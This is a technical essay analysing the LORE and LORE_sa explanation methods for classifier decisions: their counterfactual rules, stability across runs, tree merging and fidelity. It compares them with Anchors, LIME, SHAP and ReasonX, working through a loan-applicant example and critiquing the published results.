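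Guidotti and colleagues mention in a footnote that a path is not necessarily minimal, but they chose not to shorten the factual rules because LORE_sa's rules are already very small. But even a short rule can mislead. The rule about the 30-year-old has only three conditions, and one of them points in the wrong direction. Removing redundant conditions takes very little computation, so there seems to be little reason not to do it.

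Redundant conditions are less of a problem for counterfactual rules. Izza and colleagues prove that minimal answers to "why not another class?" cannot be arbitrarily shorter than paths, as answers to "why this class?" can. A redundant condition may raise the count for one path, but by the argument above it cannot raise the lowest count over all paths. It can still clutter the rule that the user sees. The man's counterfactual rule includes "sex = male", which the path needs because the tree denies loans to girls of 17 and under whatever their income. But at 22 he would get the loan with an income above 900 whether he was a man or a woman, so he could easily conclude wrongly from the rule that his sex still mattered.

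### A region or a single point

The usual alternative to a counterfactual rule is a single altered record, an approach that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced to research on explaining classifiers. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, write the search for this record as

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

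where f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the desired output, d is a distance and λ is a weight. Maximizing over λ makes any miss of the desired output very expensive, so the search settles on the closest record that reaches it.

For the loan applicant, the method of Wachter and colleagues might return the same record that LORE constructs, with an income just above the threshold. It optimizes on the model itself, so no surrogate can introduce an error. Its distance also accounts for the size of a change, which LORE's count does not. But one record shows only that the model would grant the loan at that exact point. The applicant doesn't learn whether he would also get it with a slightly higher income, or at age 24.

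A counterfactual rule covers every man of 25 or younger with an income above 900, but its outcome is guaranteed only for the tree. The rule sets no upper limit on income, while the records used to fit the tree cluster around the applicant's income, so the tree is extrapolating at much higher incomes. LORE_sa pairs a rule with a checked counterfactual instance, which is a reasonable compromise as long as the reader knows that only the instance has been checked.

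### Querying the tree with ReasonX

Two of LORE's inventors, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, later worked with Laura State to build ReasonX, a more flexible way to extract answers from a tree. Users describe the explanation they want as a set of constraints. The tree can be the classifier itself or a surrogate for a black box, including a local surrogate like LORE's, since ReasonX leaves generating the neighborhood to other software.

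ReasonX treats each path as a set of linear inequalities. The user declares a factual instance F and a contrastive instance CE with another class, then adds constraints that link the two, such as CE.sex = F.sex or CE.age ≥ F.age. ReasonX combines every path that F could follow with every path that CE could follow, adds the user's constraints, and discards the combinations that no pair of records can satisfy. Each remaining combination gives a region for CE. If the user asks for the closest records, ReasonX minimizes the distance separately in each region.

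With those two constraints, and ages in whole years, the loan tree would give these answers for the 22-year-old man:

| Region for the altered application | Closest record in it |
|---|---|
| male, age 22 to 25, income > 900 | age 22, income 900 + ε, no car |
| male, age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = yes | age 26, income 800, car |
| male, age > 25, income > 1500 | age 26, income 1500 + ε, no car |

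With the looser check, LORE_sa would return only the income path, because the applicant fails two conditions on each of the others. With the published test, it would reject the income path because of the age constraint and return the other two. ReasonX keeps all three, so the user can choose between a raise now and a car later. It keeps the income path because it checks whether a path and the constraints can hold together, not whether one implies the other, as LORE_sa's published test does. ReasonX also narrows the age range in the first region to 22 to 25, whereas LORE's rule keeps "age ≤ 25" from the path.

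The constraints may also involve several features at once, for example an amount in dollars that has to match an amount in euros. The factual instance can be incomplete. A user can leave out the applicant's income or give only a range, and get answers for everyone who fits the description. One query can also cover two trees. State and colleagues trained two trees on separate halves of an income dataset to imitate a model before and after retraining. For one person, the first tree changed its decision at a capital gain above 5,095.5 and the second at 5,119. A capital gain of 5,100 would therefore change the first tree's decision but not the second's. A query for a region that changes the decision in both trees returns the stricter threshold, 5,119.

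ReasonX also tests whole regions on the black box. By default, it draws 10,000 points uniformly from a region, queries the black box about each, and reports the share that gets the desired class. In one example with a boosted ensemble of trees as the black box, the surrogate agreed with it on 92% of held-out records, but 99.8% of the points drawn from the contrastive region got the desired class. This is much better evidence for a rule than a check at one point. However, the test works only if the region has bounds on every continuous feature and fixes the values of all the others, and uniform sampling includes combinations of values that may never occur in real life.

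State and colleagues compared ReasonX with DiCE, a method that generates several varied counterfactual instances, on 100 people from the same income dataset. Using a surrogate tree with three levels, ReasonX found records at an average distance of 0.065, against 0.82 or more for DiCE, though it had no answer for 4% of the people. The gap is partly because ReasonX looks for a change in the tree's decision, while DiCE looks for a change in the black box's. A record just across the tree's boundary may not change the black box's decision, and the shorter distance is an advantage only when that decision changes too.

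They also compared ReasonX's factual rules with those from Anchors, requiring 95% confidence for both. ReasonX's rules had a precision of 0.98 and a coverage of 0.69, against 0.93 and 0.17 for Anchors. But ReasonX returned a rule for only 70% of the people, while Anchors returned one for everybody. The missing 30% are probably the harder cases, which makes the averages difficult to compare.

A tree can supply counterfactuals only if its neighborhood crosses the decision boundary, whatever query language is used. On a German credit dataset, State and colleagues fitted local surrogates to neighborhoods in which only the continuous features varied. The trees agreed with the black box 95% of the time, but ReasonX found a contrastive rule for only 65% of the applicants. State and colleagues attribute the failures to neighborhoods too narrow to reach the other class, a problem that LORE's separate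 search for records of that class is meant to prevent. Defining "close" also remains difficult in ReasonX, and State and colleagues caution that the nearest alternative is not necessarily the easiest to achieve.

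## Repeated runs, and merging several trees for stability

Two runs of LORE on the same applicant can produce different rules, even when the applicant's data and the lender's software are unchanged. One run might attribute the denial to income alone and the next to income and the lack of a car. An applicant who saw both rules would have good reason to distrust them. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE's consistency with Anchors' in 2018, and they later designed LORE_sa largely to make the rules more consistent.

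### Why the rules change

The genetic algorithm is partly random, so every run trains the tree on different records. In the clerk's case, one neighborhood might contain no incomes between 880 and 905, and another none between 895 and 940. The two trees would then place their thresholds differently, even though the software switches at 900 both times.

Tree fitting can amplify such differences. If income and age separate the records almost equally well, a handful of records can determine which feature is tested at the root. That test splits the records between the branches, so it affects every later test.

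Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, measured this effect on ten public datasets. They divided each dataset into ten parts and trained a model on each choice of nine. Repeating this for five different divisions gave 50 models. Two training sets from the same division share eight ninths of their records. For each pair of models, they computed the correlation between the sets of features the two models used. Linear models were the most consistent, with correlations close to 1 on a census dataset. Decision trees were among the least consistent, as were models trained on data rebalanced by adding or removing records.

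Guidotti and Ruggieri's results are a warning for LORE, which fits a decision tree to artificial records. But they fitted their trees to whole datasets, where many features are candidates for each split. The boundary near a single instance may be simpler, in which case the trees would differ less.

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) illustrates instability with the example of a physician who relies on a tree that changes notably when someone retrains it. To reduce instability, *SIRUS* (2019) grows a random forest and keeps only the rules that recur in many of its trees. LORE_sa also grows several trees but merges them whole.

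### Stability over runs and across neighbors

Guidotti and colleagues use two measures of instability for LORE_sa. One compares explanations of the same instance over repeated runs, and the other compares explanations of similar instances. Both represent an explanation as a list e of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature that appears in the rule. For methods that return weights, each feature with a nonzero weight gets a 1.

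Over repeated runs, the instability for an instance x is

instability_runs(x) = max over i, j of ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

where e₁ to e₅ come from five runs on x. Across neighbors, it is

instability_neighbors(x) = max over xᵢ in N(x) of ‖eᵢ − e‖ / ‖xᵢ − x‖

where N(x) contains the five real instances closest to x among those to be explained. The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. Between two lists of zeros and ones, this is the square root of the number of features that appear in one rule and not in the other. Guidotti and colleagues also normalize the instances and explanations beforehand. They don't give the scale, so a score of 0.1 cannot be converted into a number of features. They caution, too, that scores on the two measures are not comparable with each other, because only the measure across neighbors divides by the distance between instances.

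Repeated runs for the same instance should ideally produce the same rule, since the black box has not changed. Fixing the random seed ensures this, but the rule remains just as arbitrary, because another seed might have produced a different one.

Even a perfect explanation method would not score zero across neighbors. In the original loan tree, a 25-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car is denied because of age, job and income. An otherwise identical clerk of 26 is denied because of age, income and the lack of a car. Both rules are exact, but they differ in two features, so the distance between them is √2 before normalization. The score also includes randomness, because the explanations of x and its neighbors come from separate runs. A low score is therefore desirable only up to a point, since a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would score zero.

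### Ten runs of LORE and Anchors

The 2018 test used a simpler measure, the Jaccard coefficient. For two sets of features A and B, it is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each instance and compared the features in the resulting rules. Higher values are better here, with a maximum of 1. The averages for a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, were:

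| Dataset | Black box | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| German credit | SVM | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | SVM | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Adult (census income) | Neural network | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Adult (census income) | SVM | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Two rules that use five features between them and share four have a coefficient of 0.8, while two rules with two features each, one of them shared, have a coefficient of 0.33. On the German data with an SVM, LORE's rules therefore used mostly the same features from run to run, while those from Anchors varied much more. The two methods were much closer on COMPAS, where their SVM scores showed no real difference: they were 0.01 apart, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.20. LORE scored higher in every combination, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the dataset.

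Anchors with low overlap can still be correct. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an instance can have several valid anchors, and two runs may find different ones because the Anchors search relies on random samples. Another run of LORE likewise produces another tree and possibly another rule. The person receiving the explanations sees the same inconsistency with either method.

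### From five neighborhoods to one tree

LORE_sa borrows its main idea from bagging, a standard way of stabilizing decision trees by training several on different samples and letting them vote. An average varies less than a single measurement, and a vote varies less than a single tree. But five trees that vote have no single path from which to read a rule. LORE_sa therefore merges them into one tree that gives the same answers as the vote:

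1. Generate five neighborhoods of 1,000 records, each from its own same-class and other-class run.
2. Label the records with the black box and fit a CART tree to each neighborhood.
3. Merge the five trees into one.
4. Prune the merged tree by removing tests whose branches all end in the same class.
5. Check that the tree gives the instance the same class as the black box. If it doesn't, return to step 1.
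6. Extract the factual rule and the counterfactual rules from the merged tree.

A restart discards all five neighborhoods, which doubles the computation needed for the explanation, but restarts are rare. Guidotti and colleagues attribute their rarity to the genetic algorithm's starting population, which consists entirely of copies of the instance.

They merged the trees with a procedure that Fan and colleagues published in 2020. It begins with the feature that the trees test most often and divides its values into ranges, using the thresholds from all the trees. For each range, it cuts every tree down to the nodes whose conditions are compatible with that range. Each cut-down tree is called a condition tree. The procedure then merges the condition trees within each range in the same way, until only leaves remain.

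Two small trees are enough to show how this works. Tree A denies a loan to everyone with an income of up to 900 and grants one to everyone else. Tree B has its threshold at 940, and at or below that income it grants loans only to car owners. Both trees test income, so income goes to the root of the merged tree, where the two thresholds create three ranges. For incomes up to 900, tree A shrinks to the leaf "deny", while tree B keeps its test for a car. Together, the condition trees give:

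| Income | Car | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 900 | no | deny | deny |
| up to 900 | yes | deny | grant |
| 900 to 940 | no | grant | deny |
| 900 to 940 | yes | grant | grant |
| above 940 | either | grant | grant |

The trees disagree in two of the five rows. In *Merging Decision Trees* (2014), Strecht, Mendes-Moreira and Soares resolved such conflicts by weighting each leaf by the share of training records that reach it, then using the class of either the heavier or the lighter leaf. They were combining hundreds of trees that predicted which students at the University of Porto would fail a course. LORE_sa uses a majority vote, which cannot tie with five trees and two classes.

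Suppose the other three trees ignore cars and have income thresholds of 910, 920 and 930. For applicants without a car, at least three of the five trees vote to deny up to an income of 920, the median of the five thresholds. Tree B always votes to approve car owners, so they are denied only up to 910. The test for a car therefore remains only between 910 and 920. Below 900 it makes no difference to the vote, so pruning removes it.

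For an applicant with an income of 800 and no car, a single tree could have put the threshold anywhere from 900 to 940, and one tree in five would have included the car in the factual rule. The merged tree leaves the car out, and its threshold is more robust because it is the median of the five, which would stay the same if the highest were 1,200 instead of 940.

Strecht and colleagues also join neighboring ranges that lead to the same class, a step that Guidotti and colleagues do not mention. Without this step, the merged tree would have separate leaves for incomes of 920 to 930, 930 to 940 and above 940, all ending in "grant". The applicant fails one condition on each of these paths, so LORE_sa would return three counterfactual rules when one would be enough.

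### The 2022 results

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE_sa with LORE, LIME, Anchors and three other methods. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. MAPLE fits a local linear model with the help of a random forest. BRL imitates the black box with a list of rules. Averaged over all datasets and black boxes, with standard deviations, the instability scores were:

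| Method | Across neighbors | Over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| LORE_sa | 0.073 ± 0.07 | 0.107 ± 0.081 |
| LORE | 0.123 ± 0.22 | 0.259 ± 0.847 |
| Anchors | 0.174 ± 0.29 | 0.651 ± 0.949 |
| SHAP | 0.608 ± 0.58 | 0.017 ± 0.052 |
| MAPLE | 0.651 ± 1.66 | deterministic |
| LIME | 0.787 ± 1.58 | 0.159 ± 0.142 |
| BRL | 0.889 ± 0.45 | deterministic |

Over repeated runs, LORE_sa's average instability is less than half of LORE's and about a sixth of Anchors'. The standard deviation fell even more, from 0.847 for LORE to 0.081 for LORE_sa. LORE's explanations must have changed drastically for some instances and hardly at all for others, and LORE_sa seems to have eliminated most of the extreme cases. Avoiding such cases may matter more than the better average to a person who needs one explanation of one decision.

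SHAP was the most stable method over repeated runs, partly because of how Guidotti and colleagues set it up. SHAP compares the instance with background records, and they gave it only one, the most central record in the training set. They note that this limits the variation between runs. The choice of background record is arbitrary, however, and they also note that a different one could lead to a different explanation.

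The paper's text contradicts its table on stability across neighbors. The text says that only SHAP and MAPLE have lower instability than LORE_sa, but in the table their instability is eight to nine times higher. SHAP is more stable than LORE_sa only over repeated runs. The text also calls BRL one of the most stable methods, but its score across neighbors is the worst of all. The table is probably more reliable, since the abstract and conclusion also present stability as LORE_sa's main advantage.

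The overall average of 0.073 for LORE_sa is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports scores across neighbors of 0.07 on the FICO credit data, 0.19 on COMPAS, 0.35 on Adult and 0.80 on the German data. If each of the ten tabular datasets counted equally, the average would be at least 0.14, even with zeros on the other six. Perhaps larger datasets had more weight. If so, the average is a poor guide to small datasets such as the German one, where the explanations were much less consistent. A significance test on the methods' ranks found no significant difference between LORE_sa and one competitor on this measure.

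### How much the merging contributes

LORE_sa differs from LORE in having five neighborhoods, a fitness function based on class probabilities, more generations and more mutation, so comparing the two cannot show which change made the explanations more stable. A variant that Guidotti and colleagues built to test the merging is more informative. Like LORE_sa, it generates five neighborhoods and fits a tree to each, but it then relabels each neighborhood with its own tree, pools the 5,000 records, and fits one final tree to them.

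This variant scored 0.083 across neighbors, against 0.073 for LORE_sa, and both scored 0.107 over repeated runs. Judging by these scores, most of the improvement seems to come from using more records or from the other changes, and how the trees are combined seems to make little difference. Guidotti and colleagues, however, conclude that merging is important for stability. Merging also produces less precise factual rules.

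The genetic search also appears to contribute little to stability. When Guidotti and colleagues replaced it with purely random neighborhoods and left the rest of LORE_sa unchanged, instability across neighbors stayed at 0.19 on COMPAS and rose slightly on Adult, from 0.35 to 0.40. The increase was large only on the German data, from 0.80 to 1.26.

They measured instability across neighbors for different numbers of trees and chose five, where it had a local minimum. If the trees only averaged out one another's errors, adding more should have reduced instability further or left it unchanged. The minimum may arise because each extra tree also adds thresholds and tests to the merged tree, or it may just be noise in the measurements.

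Other researchers have tried to stabilize the neighborhood itself. *ABLE* (2025) generates pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary near the instance and trains the local model on those pairs. Compared with baselines that included several methods derived from LIME, its variants ranked best for stability in 12 of 18 cases, with ties in 4.

### Same features, different rules

All these scores depend only on which features appear in an explanation. The rules "age ≤ 25" and "age ≤ 60" count as identical, and so do "age ≤ 25" and "age > 25". Suppose five runs for an applicant who was denied a loan produce the rules "income ≤ 850", "income ≤ 900", "income ≤ 1,000", "income ≤ 1,400" and "income ≤ 2,000". The instability over these runs is zero and the Jaccard coefficient is 1, although the applicant would draw very different conclusions from the first rule and the last.

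The loss of information is especially serious for LORE because its advantage over LIME is that it gives thresholds. The loss also makes the comparison with LIME and SHAP hard to interpret. A method that gives every feature a nonzero weight always produces the same list of ones, so it looks perfectly stable even if the weights change completely from run to run.

Conversely, rules with different features can describe nearly the same people. If almost everyone with a high income also owns a car, a rule about income and a rule about cars cover similar groups, yet their Jaccard coefficient is zero. Guidotti and Ruggieri distinguish comparing models' wording from comparing their predictions, and note that redundant features can make the wording unstable while the predictions stay the same. They favor comparing the wording because that is what people read. For rules with thresholds, reporting both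 comparisons would be useful, for example by adding the share of records on which two rules agree.

Neither LORE paper gives a separate stability score for the counterfactual rules. These are the rules an applicant might act on, and they depend on thresholds even more than the factual rule does. If one run produces a rule that requires an income above 900 and the next produces one that requires 1,100, the applicant needs to know this before asking for a raise.

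### Queries and running time

With 500 records per run, 20 generations and five neighborhoods, LORE_sa makes about 2 × 500 × 20 × 5 = 100,000 queries per explanation, ten times as many as the 2018 version. Caching helps less than it does for LORE, because crossover and mutation leave only 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of each generation unchanged. If the black box takes 10 milliseconds per record and handles records one at a time, 100,000 queries take almost 17 minutes.

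Guidotti and colleagues report an average running time of 316 seconds over all datasets and black boxes, with a standard deviation of 186. The variant without merging took 285 seconds, so merging accounts for about a tenth of the total. They also give times in seconds for SVMs on three datasets:

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LIME | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
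| Anchors | 4.5 | 101.6 | 2.8 |
| LORE_sa | 8.0 | 62.5 | 7.8 |
| BRL | 53.2 | 621.2 | 33.1 |
| MAPLE | 743.6 | 34,643.0 | 273.1 |

These times are far below the overall average, so some of the other combinations must have taken much longer than 316 seconds. Guidotti and colleagues do not explain the gap. They say that generating neighborhoods takes more than 90% of LORE_sa's time and that its ten genetic runs could proceed in parallel because they are independent. This would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of queries, so the cost would stay the same for a user who pays per query.

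The LORE_sa package may not give the stability that the 2022 paper reports, because the example on the project's GitHub page, KDD Lab's *LORE sa*, uses only a single tree. The documentation also lists a "supertree" surrogate, apparently a merged tree. For a single tree, the results for LORE are probably a better guide than those for LORE_sa. Users can check stability by explaining the same instance several times with different seeds and comparing the thresholds as well as the features. At the package's default settings, five such runs take about 90,000 queries, nearly as many as one explanation from the published LORE_sa algorithm.

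## Scores on generated data, and the comparison with Anchors

A rule that stays the same from run to run can still describe the black box inaccurately. Guidotti and colleagues mostly used the artificial records LORE had generated to measure how well its trees and rules match the black box. The scores are very high, but a tree can match the black box on every generated record and still put the decision boundary in the wrong place.

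### Hit, fidelity and rule-level fidelity

The 2018 paper has three main measures of agreement between the surrogate tree and the black box. They differ in the records on which the comparison takes place:

| Measure | Records |
|---|---|
| Hit | The instance itself |
| Fidelity | The whole neighborhood, which is also the tree's training data |
| Rule-level fidelity ("l-fidelity") | The part of the neighborhood that matches the factual rule |

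Hit is a minimum requirement, because a surrogate that returned "deny" for every record would score a perfect hit for every denied applicant. Anchors always has a hit rate of 100%, because it searches only for rules that predict the class the black box gave the instance.

For fidelity and rule-level fidelity, Guidotti and colleagues report the F1-score,

F1 = 2a / (2a + e)

where a is the number of records that both the tree and the black box assign to a chosen class, and e is the number on which they disagree. In 2022 they switched to plain accuracy for fidelity. If the two classes are about equally common, F1 and accuracy are nearly the same. If the chosen class is rare, F1 can be much lower.

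### Local trees against one global tree

The 2018 experiments used three datasets: Adult (48,842 people, classified by income), COMPAS (over 10,000 defendants) and German credit (1,000 applicants). Guidotti and colleagues trained an SVM, a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network on 80% of each dataset, then explained the models' decisions on the remaining 20%.

They first asked whether a local tree is needed at all. As an alternative, they fitted a single tree to all the test records and used it to explain every one of them:

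| Dataset | Tree | Hit | Fidelity | Rule-level fidelity | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LORE | 0.942 | 0.992 | 0.937 | 4.7 |
| COMPAS | Global | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.857 | 12 |
| German credit | LORE | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.920 | 5.0 |
| German credit | Global | 0.880 | 0.571 | 0.824 | 6 |

They describe a similar pattern for Adult, where the global tree had a fidelity of 0.750.

The global tree's low fidelity on the German data, 0.571, is mostly due to the use of the F1-score as the measure. The tree is trained on the same people whose decisions it explains, so its hit rate and its fidelity are calculated from the same predictions. It agrees with the black box on 88% of them. With 200 test applicants, that is 176 agreements and 24 disagreements. If only 16 of the agreements concern the rarer class, the F1-score for that class is 2 × 16 / (2 × 16 + 24), or 0.571. LORE's neighborhoods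 are meant to contain both classes equally, which keeps F1 close to accuracy.

Hit rate is a fairer comparison, and LORE leads on it by about four percentage points. The test is also harder for LORE, because its search is designed to keep the instance itself out of the training data. The clearest benefit of the local tree is its smaller size. On COMPAS it has fewer than half as many levels as the global tree, so its rules are shorter.

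### Hit rates against LIME

LIME's linear model can also classify the instance, so it has a hit rate too. Guidotti and colleagues tried explanations with two to ten features and kept LIME's best result, a generous arrangement for LIME:

| Black box | German: LORE | German: LIME | COMPAS: LORE | COMPAS: LIME | Adult: LORE | Adult: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.941 | 0.826 | 0.901 | 0.824 |
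| Neural network | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| SVM | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.900 | 0.985 | 0.987 |

LORE is ahead in six of the nine combinations and LIME in three. LIME's only large win is for the neural network on Adult, where LORE's tree misclassified about 8% of the instances and LIME's linear model almost none. LORE won every comparison on random forests, perhaps because a forest's boundary consists of steps parallel to the axes, which a tree can copy but a linear model can't. A neural network's boundary is usually smoother and suits a linear model better.

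LORE's fidelity was also higher than LIME's and varied less. In the 2022 experiments, on ten tabular datasets, Guidotti and colleagues report 0.996 for LORE and 0.904 for LIME. This comparison is less fair than the one on hit rates. They don't mention using LIME's distance weights when they score it. If they left the weights out, LIME's score is lowered by errors on distant inputs, which its fitting procedure discounts by design, whereas few of LORE's records are distant. They also report rule-level fidelity for LIME, which produces no rule, without explaining which records they used.

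### Genetic against other neighborhoods

To test the genetic algorithm, Guidotti and colleagues kept the tree fitting and replaced the neighborhood. The simplest substitute was the 100 test records closest to the instance. They also tried adding random records to these 100, and then either thinning out the result or duplicating records until the classes were balanced. Averaged over all datasets and black boxes, the 2018 scores were:

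| Neighborhood | Hit | Fidelity | Rule-level fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (LORE) | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.959 |
| 100 nearest test records | 0.924 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| Nearest plus random records | 0.946 | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| The same, thinned out | 0.916 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| The same, balanced by duplication | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.953 |

Balancing by duplication had a slightly higher hit rate than LORE, although Guidotti and colleagues conclude that LORE outperformed all the alternatives. Duplication also closed about two thirds of the fidelity gap between the random and genetic neighborhoods, and most of the gap in rule-level fidelity. Much of LORE's advantage may therefore come from having enough records of both classes, which does not require a genetic algorithm. The duplicates may have inflated the fidelity somewhat, since a tree that classifies one copy correctly does the same for the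 rest.

LORE's rule-level fidelity averages 0.959, but the rule fails almost completely in a few cases. The standard deviation is 0.19, and scores between 0 and 1 with this average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.20. A value this close to the maximum is possible only if almost every score is near 1 or near 0. So the rule agrees with the black box on nearly all the records it covers in roughly 96 cases out of 100, and on hardly any in the other four. The hit rate is almost the same, at 0.962, so these failures are probably the cases in which the tree misclassifies the instance. LORE_sa restarts when the tree and the black box disagree, which is a sensible response to such failures.

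The LORE_sa paper has a cleaner test, which swaps the genetic neighborhoods for purely random ones and leaves everything else alone:

| Dataset | Neighborhood | Fidelity | Coverage | Precision | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Genetic | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 3.7 |
| Adult | Random | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 4.7 |
| COMPAS | Genetic | 0.99 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS | Random | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 3.8 |
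| German credit | Genetic | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| German credit | Random | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.3 |

Fidelity and precision were higher with genetic neighborhoods than with random ones on every dataset. The largest gap was for random forests, where fidelity was 0.97 with the genetic search and 0.76 without it. When Guidotti and colleagues grouped the results by black box, random neighborhoods gave simpler rules and much higher coverage, which they attribute to a coarser approximation of the decision boundary.

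The German results have a problem that the perfect fidelity of 1.00 does not show. A rule with perfect precision that covers 87% of the neighborhood means that at least 87% of the records have the same class as the instance, so the neighborhoods were far from balanced. A likely cause is the later fitness function, which can rank near copies of the instance above records of another class. The average rule has 0.98 conditions, so some rules must have none. Such a rule comes from a tree with a single leaf, which yields no counterfactual rules.

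### The tree's training data as its test

A tree about five levels deep is usually too small to memorize 1,000 arbitrary labels, so memorization, which often explains high scores on training data, is a minor concern for LORE. A fidelity of 0.99 shows that a few conditions are enough to separate the classes in the neighborhood.

The more serious problem is that the generator produces both the data the tree is fitted on and the data it is tested on. If the generator misses part of the decision boundary, the tree's measured fidelity does not fall. The gap between the two groups of records does not lower fidelity either, although it makes the thresholds less exact.

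*ABLE* illustrates the problem with a linear surrogate for an instance far from the boundary. The line gives every neighbor the same class as the black box does, but it runs in a different direction from the nearest part of the real boundary. Testing the line on held-out neighbors would not reveal the error, because they would come from the same uninformative region.

Comparing the methods is also difficult because each is scored on its own generated data. LORE's 0.993 and the random neighborhood's 0.904 are scores on different records. The random records may be harder to classify because they are spread over a larger area with a more complicated boundary, so we can't tell from the scores which tree is more accurate close to the instance. A fairer comparison could test both trees on both neighborhoods, or on a new set of records that neither method generated.

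Laugel and colleagues took the second approach in 2018, scoring every surrogate on the same ball around the instance. In their half-moon example, LIME scored clearly worse in small balls than in large ones, a weakness that a score on LIME's own widely spread sample would tend to hide. But a ball too small to reach the boundary contains only one class, so a surrogate that always returns that class is right everywhere in it. Because the radius affects the score, it helps to report scores for several radii.

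Neither LORE paper includes such a like-for-like test. Three of LORE's inventors have since become more critical of local surrogates in general. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of the surrogates' weaknesses, including instability and misleading behavior, mainly to bias and random variation in the generated neighborhoods. It proposes training one explanation model for all instances instead.

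### How LORE and Anchors differ in design

LORE and Anchors both return a short rule for one decision, which makes Anchors the natural competitor. They arrive at the rule in very different ways:

| | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the rule | A path in a fitted tree | A search that adds one condition at a time |
| Thresholds | Learned by the tree | Chosen from ranges fixed in advance |
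| Precision | No set minimum | At least 95%, with a statistical guarantee |
| Artificial records | Concentrated near the instance | Drawn from the wider dataset |
| Counterfactual rules | Yes | No |

The guarantee in Anchors has the form

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where A is the rule, τ is the required precision and δ is the accepted risk of error. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. If it's unclear whether a promising rule is precise enough, the program keeps drawing records that match the rule until it can tell. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search, describes the trade-off involved. Each added condition tends to raise precision and lower coverage, so the rule gradually turns from a general statement into one about a particular input.

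LORE never tests its factual rule on fresh records, but a user easily could. Suppose the user draws 59 random records that match the rule, and the black box gives all of them the expected class. The user can then be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 95%, because a less precise rule would pass with a probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. This test takes far fewer queries than the thousands that LORE needs to build the neighborhood. Like the guarantee in Anchors, the result would apply to the distribution that the records are drawn from.

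For tabular data, Anchors keeps the features in the rule fixed and copies all the others from a single real record. The copied features therefore fit together, whereas LORE's mutation draws each feature separately. Odd combinations are still possible if the fixed features do not suit the copied ones. Anchors needs a set of real records for this, while LORE needs only the distribution of each feature.

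Anchors also requires the user to divide continuous features into ranges beforehand. The Alan Turing Institute lists this among the method's limitations because the ranges can lose detail and create arbitrary thresholds. Suppose the lender's software denies clerks with incomes up to 900, but one of the preset ranges runs from 700 to 1,200. The clerk with an income of 800 falls into that range along with people who get the loan. Adding conditions on other features may not help, since the range would still include both groups. The search might then return a poor rule or none. LORE's tree can place a threshold anywhere between two generated records, so it can get much closer to 900.

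LORE's main addition is its counterfactual rules, and Guidotti and colleagues see no clear way to extend Anchors to produce them. The researchers also found LORE's rules more stable than those of Anchors over repeated runs.

### Two rules for one applicant

The German credit applicant whose explanations appeared side by side in the journal version shows what the design differences mean in practice. LORE's rule for class 0 was "credit amount > 836, other debtors = none, credit history = critical account". The anchor was "credit history = critical account, duration ≤ 18 months". Three hypothetical applicants, all with a critical account, would fare differently under the two rules:

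| Amount | Duration | Other debtors | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24 months | none | class 0 | does not apply |
| 2,000 | 12 months | one | does not apply | class 0 |
| 800 | 12 months | none | class 1 | class 0 |

In the last row, LORE predicts class 1 because its counterfactual rule reverses the decision for amounts of 836 or less. The anchor predicts class 0 for the same applicant. Both explanations could be acceptable by their own standards, because an anchor may be wrong about 5% of the people it covers, and loans this small could be among the exceptions. If so, the anchor leaves out a detail that would matter to an applicant willing to borrow less. LORE's threshold could also be an error in the tree. Querying the black box about the third applicant would show which prediction is right.

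The preprint shows the same example with one more condition in LORE's rule, "housing = own". The LIME and Anchors explanations are identical in both versions. Guidotti and colleagues do not explain the change, which affects whether a reader would conclude that home ownership mattered.

### Coverage and precision

Guidotti and colleagues drew different conclusions about precision in each paper. In the 2018 preprint, they describe LORE's precision as very similar to that of Anchors. In the journal version, they write that Anchors is more precise but that its rules are less general and less stable. The 2022 results, averaged over ten tabular datasets and four kinds of black box, point the other way:

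| Method | Coverage | Precision | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.284 | 0.912 | 4.95 |
| LORE | 0.492 | 0.993 | 4.92 |
| LORE_sa | 0.742 | 0.772 | 3.99 |
| Unmerged variant of LORE_sa | 0.485 | 0.998 | 5.11 |

The unmerged variant fits one final tree to the pooled neighborhoods instead of merging five trees. In the table, LORE_sa's precision is 14 percentage points lower than that of Anchors, although Guidotti and colleagues write that all three of their methods beat Anchors on both measures. In their next sentence, they acknowledge that LORE_sa gives up some precision for its higher coverage.

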